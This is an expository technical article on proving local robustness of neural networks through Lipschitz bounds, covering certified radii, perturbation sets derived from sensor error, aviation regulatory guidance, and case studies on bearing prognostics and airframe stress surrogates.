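# Proving local robustness of neural networks from input-output smoothness in safety-critical systems

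## Why a bound on smoothness can serve as a proof

Lipschitz-based certification is a way to prove that a neural network will not fail when its input changes by a limited amount. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each class of object. The network is locally robust at an input if no change to that input up to a stated size causes a stated failure. Engineers want this property wherever a wrong output can injure someone, for instance in autonomous vehicles or in software that helps radiologists read scans. They cannot establish it by testing every nearby input because there are far too many.

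The method relies on the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on networks designed around this constant, traces the condition to an 1864 paper on Fourier series by Rudolf Lipschitz. If an engineer can prove an upper limit on L, dividing the output's distance from failure at a given input by that limit gives a distance within which no change to the input can cause failure.

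### What a test of ordinary software leaves open

For most software, a test result can't be extended to nearby inputs. Consider a program that reads a vehicle's closing speed as a whole number from 0 to 255 and returns a braking force. Suppose the sensor's maker reserved 255 to mean "no reading", and the program returns zero force for that value. The vehicle brakes hard at 254 but does not brake at all at 255, and no number of successful tests at other values would have revealed the failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) state the general limitation that the result of a software test holds only for the particular values tested.

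Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that an analogue system "can contain no hidden surprises", because continuous functions describe it and small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. An engineer can analyse such a system mathematically and then test only that the components stay within their normal range. This mathematics does not help with software, which has an enormous number of states and is described by functions that are not continuous. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that people validating safety-critical software cannot assume continuity, since software fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress has grown too large.

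Branching is the basic source of discontinuity in programs, but many programs that branch are still smooth, as Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) point out in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*. Classic sorting algorithms all branch many times, yet if each number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. Computing the absolute value of x also takes a branch, between x and −x, but the output doesn't jump because the two are equal at 0, where the program switches from one to the other. A branch causes a jump only if its two sides give different values at the switching point. A program that is smooth in this sense has no isolated peaks, so a test at one input gives information about nearby inputs.

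Continuity alone is a weak guarantee. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that a program that computes eˣ is continuous but can amplify a small input error enormously. A safety argument therefore needs a numerical bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

### A network as a chain of stretches

A standard feed-forward network alternates two kinds of operation, as Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, set out in their textbook definition. An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b of constants, the biases. An activation function then acts on each number separately. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With K affine maps, and σ for the activation, the network is

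F(x) = W_K·σ( … σ(W₂·σ(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂) … ) + b_K.

In code, ReLU is a branch that returns 0 when its input z is negative and z otherwise. The two pieces agree where they meet, at z = 0, as they do for the absolute value. The branches in a network with a million ReLUs therefore don't introduce any jumps in its output.

Measuring a rate requires measuring the size of a change, which a norm does. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. A change of (3, −4) has ℓ2 size 5 and ℓ∞ size 4. The choice of norm matters because an ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel of an image to shift a little at once, while an ℓ2 limit of the same number allows far less total change.

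Each operation in the chain can enlarge a change only by a limited factor. The biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its norm, which in ℓ2 is the spectral norm, equal to the largest singular value. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The factors multiply along the chain, so the whole network has a finite Lipschitz constant whatever its weights. Other activations behave similarly. In the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove that the exact constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, is 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. The older figure was loose but still a sound bound, meaning it is provably never smaller than the true value.

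According to Brau and colleagues, every network of standard layers is Lipschitz, except those with the attention layers used in language models. Attention layers multiply together quantities computed from the input, and such a product can grow steeper without limit, as x² does. Over a bounded region, though, the slope of x² is limited. Between −1 and 1, for example, it is at most 2. It is therefore useful to distinguish the global Lipschitz constant, which covers all inputs, from a local one, which covers only a stated region such as a ball around one input.

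### The path inequality

The derivatives of a network show where its rate of change comes from. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and for a very small change δ the output changes by approximately J(x)·δ. In a ReLU network the Jacobian has a simple form:

J(x) = W_K·D_{K−1}(x)·W_{K−1} ⋯ D₁(x)·W₁.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that passes its input through and a 0 for every ReLU that outputs zero. The weights are fixed, so only the pattern of ones and zeros depends on x.

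For a change δ that is not small, one walks in a straight line from x to x + δ and adds up the contributions along the way:

F(x + δ) − F(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ)·δ dt.

The norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm, and at each point the matrix J stretches δ by at most ‖J‖. Hence

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ (largest ‖J‖ along the path) · ‖δ‖.

Methods in this field build on that inequality. If a constant L is at least as large as ‖J‖ everywhere, the bound no longer depends on the path from x to x + δ, and the output changes by at most L·‖δ‖ for every x and every δ.

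A Lipschitz constant is incomplete without a named norm, because the matrix norm used to compute it has to match the norms that measure the input and the output. For example, the function 3x₁ − 4x₂ has the Jacobian (3, −4). An ℓ2 step of length 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5, since the row has ℓ2 length 5. An ℓ∞ step of 0.1 can move both coordinates by 0.1 in their worst directions and change the output by 0.7, because the factor is then |3| + |−4| = 7.

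Luo and colleagues state that the Lipschitz constant over a region equals the largest gradient norm there, provided the region is convex. Convexity ensures that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A ball satisfies this condition.

### Why the kinks of ReLU do no damage

The derivation used derivatives, but ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If a path only crosses such kinks, we can cut it at each crossing, apply the inequality to each piece, and add the results. A path that runs along a kink is harder to handle. For example, ReLU(x₁) + x₂ has no gradient anywhere on the line x₁ = 0, so the Jacobian doesn't exist at any point on a path along that line.

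Rademacher's theorem, published in 1919, covers this case. It states that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points where it is not differentiable have zero volume. The theorem applies to the network because the chain of stretches has already shown that the network is Lipschitz. Suppose we shift the path sideways by a tiny amount. Almost every shifted copy meets the non-differentiable points in a set of zero length, which contributes nothing to the integral, so the inequality holds on that copy. As the shift shrinks to zero, the outputs at the copy's ends converge to those at the original ends because the network is continuous. The inequality therefore holds for the original path too, with the Jacobian norms taken from points immediately beside it.

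Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, made this exact. They use Frank Clarke's generalized Jacobian, which at a kink is the set of all limits of nearby ordinary Jacobians, together with the weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, it is the interval from 0 to 1. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm in these sets over the region. An average of matrices cannot have a larger norm than the largest among them, so including the kinks does not raise the maximum. *LipBaB* (2021), which describes an algorithm for computing the constant exactly, therefore leaves the non-differentiable points out of the calculation.

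Software that computes derivatives automatically can still return a wrong value at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x and so has slope 1. The PyTorch library sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and returns 2 at x = 0. The same convention can also underestimate the slope, which is the dangerous kind of error. It gives slope 0 at x = 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. Letting the slope of ReLU at each kink range over the whole interval from 0 to 1 fixes this. The second expression then yields every value from 0 to 2, including the true slope. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) identifies Clarke's version of the chain rule as the general rule behind this. It gives a set that contains the true generalized derivative and may be larger, so a bound computed layer by layer may be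 too large but is never too small.

### From a rate to a certified radius

Suppose a network has a single output f(x), a safety score, and failure means f(x) ≤ 0. In the worst case a change δ lowers the score by L·‖δ‖, so

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − L·‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < f(x)/L. That quotient is a certified radius: no input closer to x than f(x)/L causes failure. The network has to run only once, at x itself.

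If the score is 6 and the constant L is 2, the radius is 3. An engineer who can prove only that L is at most 12 gets a radius of 0.5, which is less useful but still correct. If the engineer instead used the largest slope found by random sampling, say 1, the claimed radius would be 6 and might be wrong, so the proof requires a sound bound on L. A local constant works in the same formula, as long as the input changes stay inside the region where it holds.

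The certified radius is a lower bound on the true distance to failure. They are equal only if the score falls at the full rate L along the whole of the shortest path to failure. Usually the score falls more slowly, for example because L was set by a steeper region elsewhere, so the radius understates the distance.

A classifier takes one more step. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest, and its margin is the top score minus the runner-up. A change of input can hurt twice, by lowering the top score and by raising a rival. Write y for the winning class and j for any other. The difference F_y − F_j is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has a 1 in position y, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has ℓ2 length √2, so the difference changes by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and the winner keeps its place whenever

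‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

This is the ℓ2 result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The margin can be computed from the scores before the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 3, the radius is about 0.35. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the condition for other norms. For ℓ∞, the factor √2 becomes 2, and L must be the Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞.

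This formula cannot be improved using only L and the margin. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that there is always some function with the same constant whose top score falls by half the margin, and whose runner-up rises by the other half, at exactly the certified distance. More information about the network can improve the result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a certifier that computes a separate constant for each difference F_y − F_j. If two scores tend to rise and fall together, their difference changes little, and its constant can be much smaller than √2·L.

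### Smooth scores and abrupt decisions

The list of scores a classifier computes is Lipschitz, but its answer can jump from "pedestrian" at one input to "shadow" at a neighbouring one. Brau and colleagues point out that no classifier can be Lipschitz in the strict sense unless it always gives the same answer, because every Lipschitz function is continuous. The jump comes from the last operation, picking the largest score, which is an ordinary branch of the kind Parnas worried about.

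Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the same split in a route planner. If each road becomes slightly longer, the length of the shortest route changes slightly, but the route itself may switch to completely different roads. In both cases, the jump can occur only where two candidates tie. For a classifier, that is where the margin is zero, and the certified radius is a proven lower bound on the input's distance from any such point.

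The certificate proves only that the prediction is stable. If the classifier is confidently wrong at x, this calculation proves that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

### Adversarial examples and the size of the constant

Interest in local robustness began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that changes that are hard or impossible to see can make a network mislabel an image. They searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label, using a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every network they studied and every image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. For instance, they imperceptibly altered a varied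 set of photographs so that AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, labelled all of them "ostrich".

Their experiments on handwritten digits show that such inputs exist near practically every image, but random testing almost never finds them. For a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average change of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Over the 784 pixels of an image, that amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, about 1.7 times as large, produced an error rate of 0% in the same network.

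Szegedy and colleagues then looked in the layers for the source of the instability by computing an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The right-hand column shows these bounds multiplied together.

| AlexNet layer | Bound on the stretch | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
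| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Although no single layer is extreme, the product permits an output change almost 800,000 times the input change. Even with a generous margin of 10, the classifier formula then gives a certified radius of about 0.000009. The smallest possible change to an ordinary 8-bit image, which is one pixel changed by 1/255 of its range, is more than 400 times that radius, so the certificate is valid but covers no other 8-bit image.

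It is less clear how much the table explains. Brau and colleagues say that the large bounds account for the very different scores of nearly identical images. Szegedy and colleagues were more careful, noting that these are upper bounds, so large values do not imply that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out. The examples themselves are better evidence. Rearranging the classifier formula shows that if a change δ overturns a margin m, then L is at least m/(√2·‖δ‖). Each successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the true constant, while the product of the layer norms gives an upper bound, and the gap between the two may be wide.

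AlexNet, like any network of standard layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so the proof in the previous pages applies to it. The proof is useful only if L is small enough relative to the margin. The two practical tasks are therefore to compute an upper bound close to L and to train networks for which L is small. Szegedy and colleagues suggested doing the second by penalising the bound of each layer during training.

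### A network small enough to solve by hand

A toy network makes it possible to compare the available bounds with the right answer. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output, a safety score:

f(x) = 0.1·ReLU(10·x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, with failure when f(x) ≤ 0.

In the notation above, W₁ is the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, W₂ is the row (0.1, 1), and the only bias is the final −1. At the input (2, −1) the first layer produces 20 and −1, the ReLUs turn these into 20 and 0, and the score is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1.

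The true distance to failure is 1 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Multiplying by 10 before the ReLU and by 0.1 after it has no net effect, so f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. The second term is never negative, so failure requires x₁ ≤ 1. Since x₁ starts at 2, any failing input is at least 1 away, and the point (1, −1), where f is exactly 0, is at that distance. A method that certifies a radius above 1 at this input is unsound. If a sound method certifies a radius below 1, the gap is due to its approximations.

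## Stating the property to be proved

The toy network's distance to failure at (2, −1) is 1 only because failure means a score of zero or less and both inputs may change. If the score must instead stay within 0.5 of its present value, moving x₁ from 2 to 1.5 reaches that limit, so the distance is 0.5. If failure still means a score of zero or less, but an exact instrument supplies x₁ and only x₂ can be wrong, the score is 1 + ReLU(x₂). This never drops below 1, so no change to x₂ causes failure.

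Before computing anything, an engineer has to decide which output change counts as failure, which input changes the network must withstand (the perturbation set), which norm measures the changes, and at which inputs the claim must hold. The proof takes these decisions as given, so it can't reveal a mistake in any of them.

### An unchanged class, a band or a ratio

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares the definitions of robustness that different training methods imply. Three of these definitions cover most of the field. Below, r is the largest allowed change in the input and τ is the largest allowed change in the output.

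| Property | Condition for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r |
|---|---|
| Unchanged class | The top-scoring class at x + δ is still y |
| Output band | ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ τ |
| Bounded ratio | ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖ |

A regression network, which outputs a quantity such as a temperature, has no classes, so only the band and the ratio apply to it.

A bound L on the ratio implies a band of τ = L·r, but a band does not imply a useful bound on the ratio. For example, an output that rises by 0.09 while the input moves by 0.001, and is flat everywhere else, stays within a band of 0.1 for any r, yet its ratio reaches 90. Casadio and colleagues add that some functions satisfy a band but no bound on the ratio, however large L is. A function with a jump at x is one example, but a network of standard layers can't have such a jump.

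If every score moves by less than half the margin between the top two scores, the runner-up cannot overtake the winner. A band that keeps scores within that limit therefore guarantees an unchanged class, so the two properties can disagree only where the margin is small. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 7 that resembles a 9. The table applies a band of 5 percentage points to their four cases.

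| Confidence in "7" before | After | Class unchanged? | Within the band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| 85% | 45% | No | No |
| 51% | 91% | Yes | No |
| 51% | 49% | No | Yes |

Casadio and colleagues agree with the band's result in the last two rows. They argue that a little noise should not raise the network's confidence by 40 points, and that a near-tie can reasonably go either way. They advise against class-based definitions where there is a choice. This advice suits a network whose scores feed a further calculation. It is harder to accept for a vehicle that brakes on the label "pedestrian", because the band permits a two-point change in the score that can release the brakes. The choice should depend on whether the next component uses the score or the label.

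The ratio in the table compares x + δ only with x itself. A local Lipschitz constant limits the ratio between every pair of points in the ball, which is a stronger condition. For example, let f be 0 up to x = 1 and then rise linearly to 1 at x = 1.01. The ratio measured from x = 0 never exceeds 1, although the slope between x = 1 and x = 1.01 is 100. Methods that bound the Jacobian over the whole ball prove the stronger condition.

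Casadio and colleagues also find the ratio the hardest of these properties to interpret, because few people could say what it means for scores to move at most twice as far as an image does. It is usually easier to write the requirement as a band and use L only in the proof. If a sensor error of 0.5 °C may shift an estimate by at most 2 hours, the proof needs L ≤ 4 hours per degree.

Their experiment shows how much the verdicts can differ. They trained small networks of 30 ReLUs each to recognise items of clothing and German traffic signs. They ran Marabou, a program that decides such properties exactly, on 200 test images from each dataset. Each pixel could change by 0.1, the band was 10 and L was 10.

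| Property | Clothing, ordinary training | Clothing, ratio penalty | Signs, ordinary training | Signs, ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged class | 1.5% | 34% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Output band | 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Bounded ratio | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a strong property helps to prove a weaker one, but the size of the effect depends partly on the numbers chosen. A ratio of 10 over a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a band of 1, so the band they tested was ten times looser than the one the penalty aimed for. The tested band was also wide enough to allow most predictions to flip. Of the traffic-sign images, 97% stayed within the band, but only 4.5% were certain to keep the right class.

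### Changes that ought to alter the answer

Casadio and colleagues point out that requiring an unchanged class makes sense only if no true boundary between classes runs through the ball. Some images are ambiguous, and a small change to one of them should change its class. If the network's answer changes in such a case, a verifier will still report a failure, even though a competent person would also have changed their answer.

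The requirement can be impossible to satisfy. If two examples with different labels lie less than 2r apart, their balls overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to an input in the overlap. An engineer can check for this before training by finding the closest pair of differently labelled examples. Half the distance between them is an upper limit on r.

Measured quantities raise the same problem. Collins Aerospace contributed test problems to the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The problems use networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the robustness problems among them change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. If several condition readings on a bearing rose by 40%, a maintenance engineer would expect a different estimate, so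 a counterexample of that size may mean that the property is wrong rather than the network.

Collins also proposed properties that allow the output to change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the problems and describes two such properties. A monotonicity property covers shifts of 5% to 20% in one direction, and an "if-then" property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. These properties describe an expert's expectations better than a requirement that the output hardly change.

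An application expert should therefore review each counterexample before anyone retrains the network. If the expert agrees with the network, the engineer should change the property and record the reason. Without that record, an assessor cannot tell whether the engineer corrected the property or weakened it until the network passed.

### From sensor error to a perturbation set

A perturbation set is most defensible when it is based on the error of the instruments that feed the network. In the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives sensor noise as its example of the fluctuations an applicant should consider.

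Suppose a vehicle measures its distance to an obstacle with a sensor whose data sheet gives a maximum error of 0.5 m. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 m can add another 0.05 m. The reading may also be 50 milliseconds old when the network receives it, and at a closing speed of 20 m/s the gap shrinks by 1 m in that time. The worst-case total error is 1.55 m, about three times the figure on the data sheet. The delay can only make the true gap shorter than the reading, so a symmetric range of ±1.55 m is safe but larger than necessary.

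Many data sheets give the standard deviation σ of the error instead of its maximum. No finite limit covers every error in that case, so the engineer has to choose one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a limit of 3σ covers 99.73% of the readings of one instrument. With 216 independent inputs, however, all of them stay within 3σ only 0.9973²¹⁶ ≈ 56% of the time. To keep all of them within the limit 99.73% of the time, the engineer needs a limit of about 4.4σ on each input. The safety argument still has to account for the remaining 0.27%.

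The limits must also refer to the numbers that enter the network. Image software often subtracts an average from each pixel and divides by a standard deviation, such as 0.25. A change of 0.01 at the camera then becomes 0.04 at the network, and a certified radius of 0.01 in the network's units covers only 0.0025 at the camera. The engineer can convert the radius or treat the preprocessing as the network's first layer.

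### Inputs in different units

A single radius makes little sense when one input is in metres and another in degrees. Suppose the vehicle's network outputs a safety score, currently 0.6, and a score of zero or less counts as failure. Suppose also that someone has proved the following limits on how fast the score can fall as each input changes.

| Input | Largest error | Largest fall in score per unit | Fall at the largest error |
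|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.55 m | 0.1 per m | 0.155 |
| Closing speed | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 per m/s | 0.100 |
| Road temperature | 2 °C | 0.01 per °C | 0.020 |

All three errors together lower the score by at most 0.275, so the network is safe by a wide margin. We can obtain this result from a Lipschitz constant by dividing each input by its error limit. Each scaled input then has an error of at most 1, so the perturbation set becomes the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. In these units, the ℓ∞ constant is 0.275 and the certified radius is 0.6/0.275 ≈ 2.2, more than twice the required radius. The network doesn't need retraining, because multiplying each column of the first weight matrix by the matching error limit gives the same function in the new units.

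Without scaling, the same facts don't yield a proof. The ℓ2 constant is √(0.1² + 0.5² + 0.01²) = 0.51, which gives a radius of about 1.18 in a mixture of metres, metres per second and degrees. The largest combined error has length √(1.55² + 0.2² + 2²) ≈ 2.54, well outside the ball, mostly because of the error in temperature, which barely affects the score. Recording distance in kilometres would raise the constant to about 100 and shrink the radius to 0.006, even though the physical situation would be the same.

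Engineers often state errors as a percentage of the reading, which suits an instrument whose error grows in proportion to what it measures. For other instruments, a perturbation set defined this way can leave out real errors. A thermometer's error is no smaller at 0 °C than at 20 °C, but 5% of zero is zero, so the set at 0 °C would contain only the reading itself.

### What it costs to change norms

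Sensor limits usually form a box, which is an ℓ∞ ball after scaling, while many certification methods work in ℓ2. For d inputs the two norms are related by

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d·‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand inequality becomes an equality at the corners of the box, where every input changes by the full amount. An ℓ2 ball must reach those corners to cover the box, so its radius must be at least √d times the box's limit. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so √d is about 55, and covering a change of 8/255 in every input takes an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. A guarantee within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of only about 0.65/255 in every input, which is less than one step of brightness in an 8-bit image. For the vehicle's three sensors, √d is only about 1.7.

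A robustness certificate for an ℓ∞ ball also holds for the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, because the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball.

The factor √d is the worst case, so computing the ℓ∞ constant directly often gives a tighter bound than converting from the ℓ2 constant. For a single score, the ℓ∞ constant is √d times the ℓ2 constant only if all inputs influence the score equally at the steepest point. If a score depends on only 10 of the 3,072 inputs, the ℓ∞ constant is at most √10 ≈ 3.2 times the ℓ2 constant, and multiplying by √3,072 ≈ 55 instead would discard most of the radius.

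### Stable and wrong

A network that ignores its input and always returns "no obstacle" has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it satisfies every stability property. Correctness therefore requires separate evidence.

Published definitions differ on whether the prediction must also be correct. In Casadio and colleagues' version of the unchanged class, y is the true label, so a wrong prediction counts as a failure even if it is stable. Their band compares the network only with its own output at x. They prefer to keep accuracy and stability separate so that training can weigh one against the other. An engineer who separates them also needs to report how often both hold. If a classifier is right on 90% of test inputs and certified stable on 70%, the share that is both right and certified stable, called certified robust accuracy, can be anything from 60% to 70%.

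For a regression network, a band limits the error at nearby inputs. Let y(x) be the true value at x. Then

|f(x + δ) − y(x + δ)| ≤ |f(x + δ) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y(x)| + |y(x) − y(x + δ)|.

The first term on the right is at most τ, and a test measures the second. The last term depends on what δ represents. If δ is sensor noise, the component hasn't changed and the term is zero. An estimate that is 10 hours off at x, with τ = 5 hours, is then at most 15 hours off throughout the ball. If δ is a real change in the component, the engineer also needs to know how fast the true remaining life can change, which cannot be determined from the network.

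Some properties specify the correct output directly. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes using Marabou to check whether a Boeing collision-avoidance network turns the aircraft away from an intruder that is dangerously close. The property held when the two flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, but the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A stability proof could not have established that this was wrong, because it would have compared the network's outputs only with each other.

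### What aviation assessors ask for

EASA's *Concept Paper* lists objectives that the agency expects applicants to meet when seeking approval for machine learning in aviation. Several concern the properties discussed here.

| Objective | What the applicant should show |
|---|---|
| LM-11 | The training procedure is stable, for example when the training data change slightly |
| LM-12 | The trained network is stable under expected input fluctuations, over its whole operating range |
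| LM-13 | The trained network is robust in adverse conditions |
| IMP-06 | Converting the network for the target computer has not harmed its properties |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The converted network is also stable and robust |

What researchers call local robustness is closest to what EASA calls "stability". EASA reserves "robustness" for conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the operating range, and deliberately adversarial test cases. Cofer uses the word for behaviour near the edge of the operating range. EASA writes δ for the input limit and ε for the output limit, while Casadio and colleagues do the reverse.

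EASA's glossary defines a stable model as one for which ‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε. EASA prescribes neither δ nor ε, and the definition does not specify who chooses them or in what order. If it meant only that some δ exists for each ε, every network with a finite Lipschitz constant would pass, including the AlexNet whose layer bounds multiply to almost 800,000. To be useful, the requirement must fix both numbers in advance, with δ based on the sensors and ε on what the rest of the system can tolerate.

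A certificate at one input meets only part of objective LM-12, which covers the whole operating range. EASA calls formal methods (mathematical proof by computer) a promising way to meet LM-13, but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. Under LM-16, the applicant should also confirm that the stability work covered the entire range.

The *Concept Paper* is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA published a first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, according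 to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). By 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the *Concept Paper*, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. It took comments on the draft until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants how they verify a model's robustness.

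The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning assurance in aircraft is late. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it jointly, and it is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE released a draft for open consultation in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. It has not been published, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The page gives a target of June 2027 for the supporting information and use cases.

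Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. These methods still need numerical limits on the input and output changes, which must come from the application.

### A bearing and an airframe

In the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. EASA describes the result as concrete evidence that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, can help to verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It also concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks and high-dimensional inputs.

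In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), engineers at Collins, turned stability and monotonicity requirements into linear constraints that an existing verifier could check. They wanted the properties to hold everywhere, but verified them around the points of the test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, which computes a range guaranteed to contain the outputs, with simulations that search for violations. Their numerical results support using the method on this network. They left to future work both the empirical evidence and the error bounds for how well the test points represent the whole operating range.

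Cofer, who worked on the same paper, said in 2023 that detailed assurance was feasible for a network with a few scalar inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, but that complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet the same objectives.

An Airbus prototype shows what a stability check can reveal even in a small network. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, presents a surrogate model, a network that replaces a slower engineering calculation. It takes 216 loads on an aircraft and predicts 81 stresses, using two hidden layers of ReLUs with 165 neurons. The intended use is maintenance tailored to each aircraft. The property allows the inputs to vary within a box of 5% around a test point and requires every predicted stress to stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In a single formula, for every Z in the box around X,

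max over i of max( fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z) ) ≤ 0.

The check ran on 1,000 test points in up to three stages. An attack first searched for a violation. A fast method with guaranteed but loose bounds then tried to prove the remaining points stable, and an exact but slow optimisation decided the rest. About 45% of the points were unstable. The attack found all of them, but only the later stages could prove the others stable. Elsewhere in the talk, Ducoffe puts the "stability accuracy" of current models at about 40%, which does not match the 55% implied by the 45% figure, so both are best read as approximate.

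The score is low partly because a point fails if even one of the 81 stresses leaves its band. If each stress were stable at 99% of points, independently of the others, all 81 would be stable at only 0.99⁸¹ ≈ 44% of points. Ducoffe reports that most outputs were robust and that about 40% caused problems. An engineer who needs only some of the stresses for a maintenance decision could state the property for those alone. For the stresses the engineer does need, one remedy Ducoffe lists is constraining the weights during training to limit the network's Lipschitz constant.

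## Bounding the rate of change over all inputs

After training fixes a network's weights, the task is to find the smallest sound bound on its Lipschitz constant. An engineer can compute a global bound once and use it to certify any new input.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The simplest method multiplies together the largest stretch of each layer, as in the table for AlexNet. In a dense layer, where every output depends on every input, the largest stretch is the spectral norm of the weight matrix M. The power method estimates this norm by starting with a random vector v and repeatedly replacing it with MᵀMv, scaled to length 1. Each round turns v further towards the direction that M stretches most, so the length of Mv approaches the spectral norm from below. A certificate has to allow for the remaining error because the estimate can be too low.

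A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix M, but with 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels going in and coming out, M has about 4.3 billion entries. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) avoid building M by showing that MᵀMv is the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖² with respect to v, where f is the layer. Standard automatic differentiation software can therefore run the power method on the layer itself. The kernel's length is not a safe substitute for this calculation, because it can be smaller than the largest factor by which the layer stretches an input. For example, the kernel (1, 1), which adds each number in a signal to its neighbour, has length √2 but doubles a constant signal.

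Max-pooling layers keep the largest number in each small window. Scaman and Virmaux give them a constant of 1, which is right in ℓ2 if the windows don't overlap. If 3 × 3 windows start two pixels apart, one pixel can be the largest in four windows, so the constant is 2.

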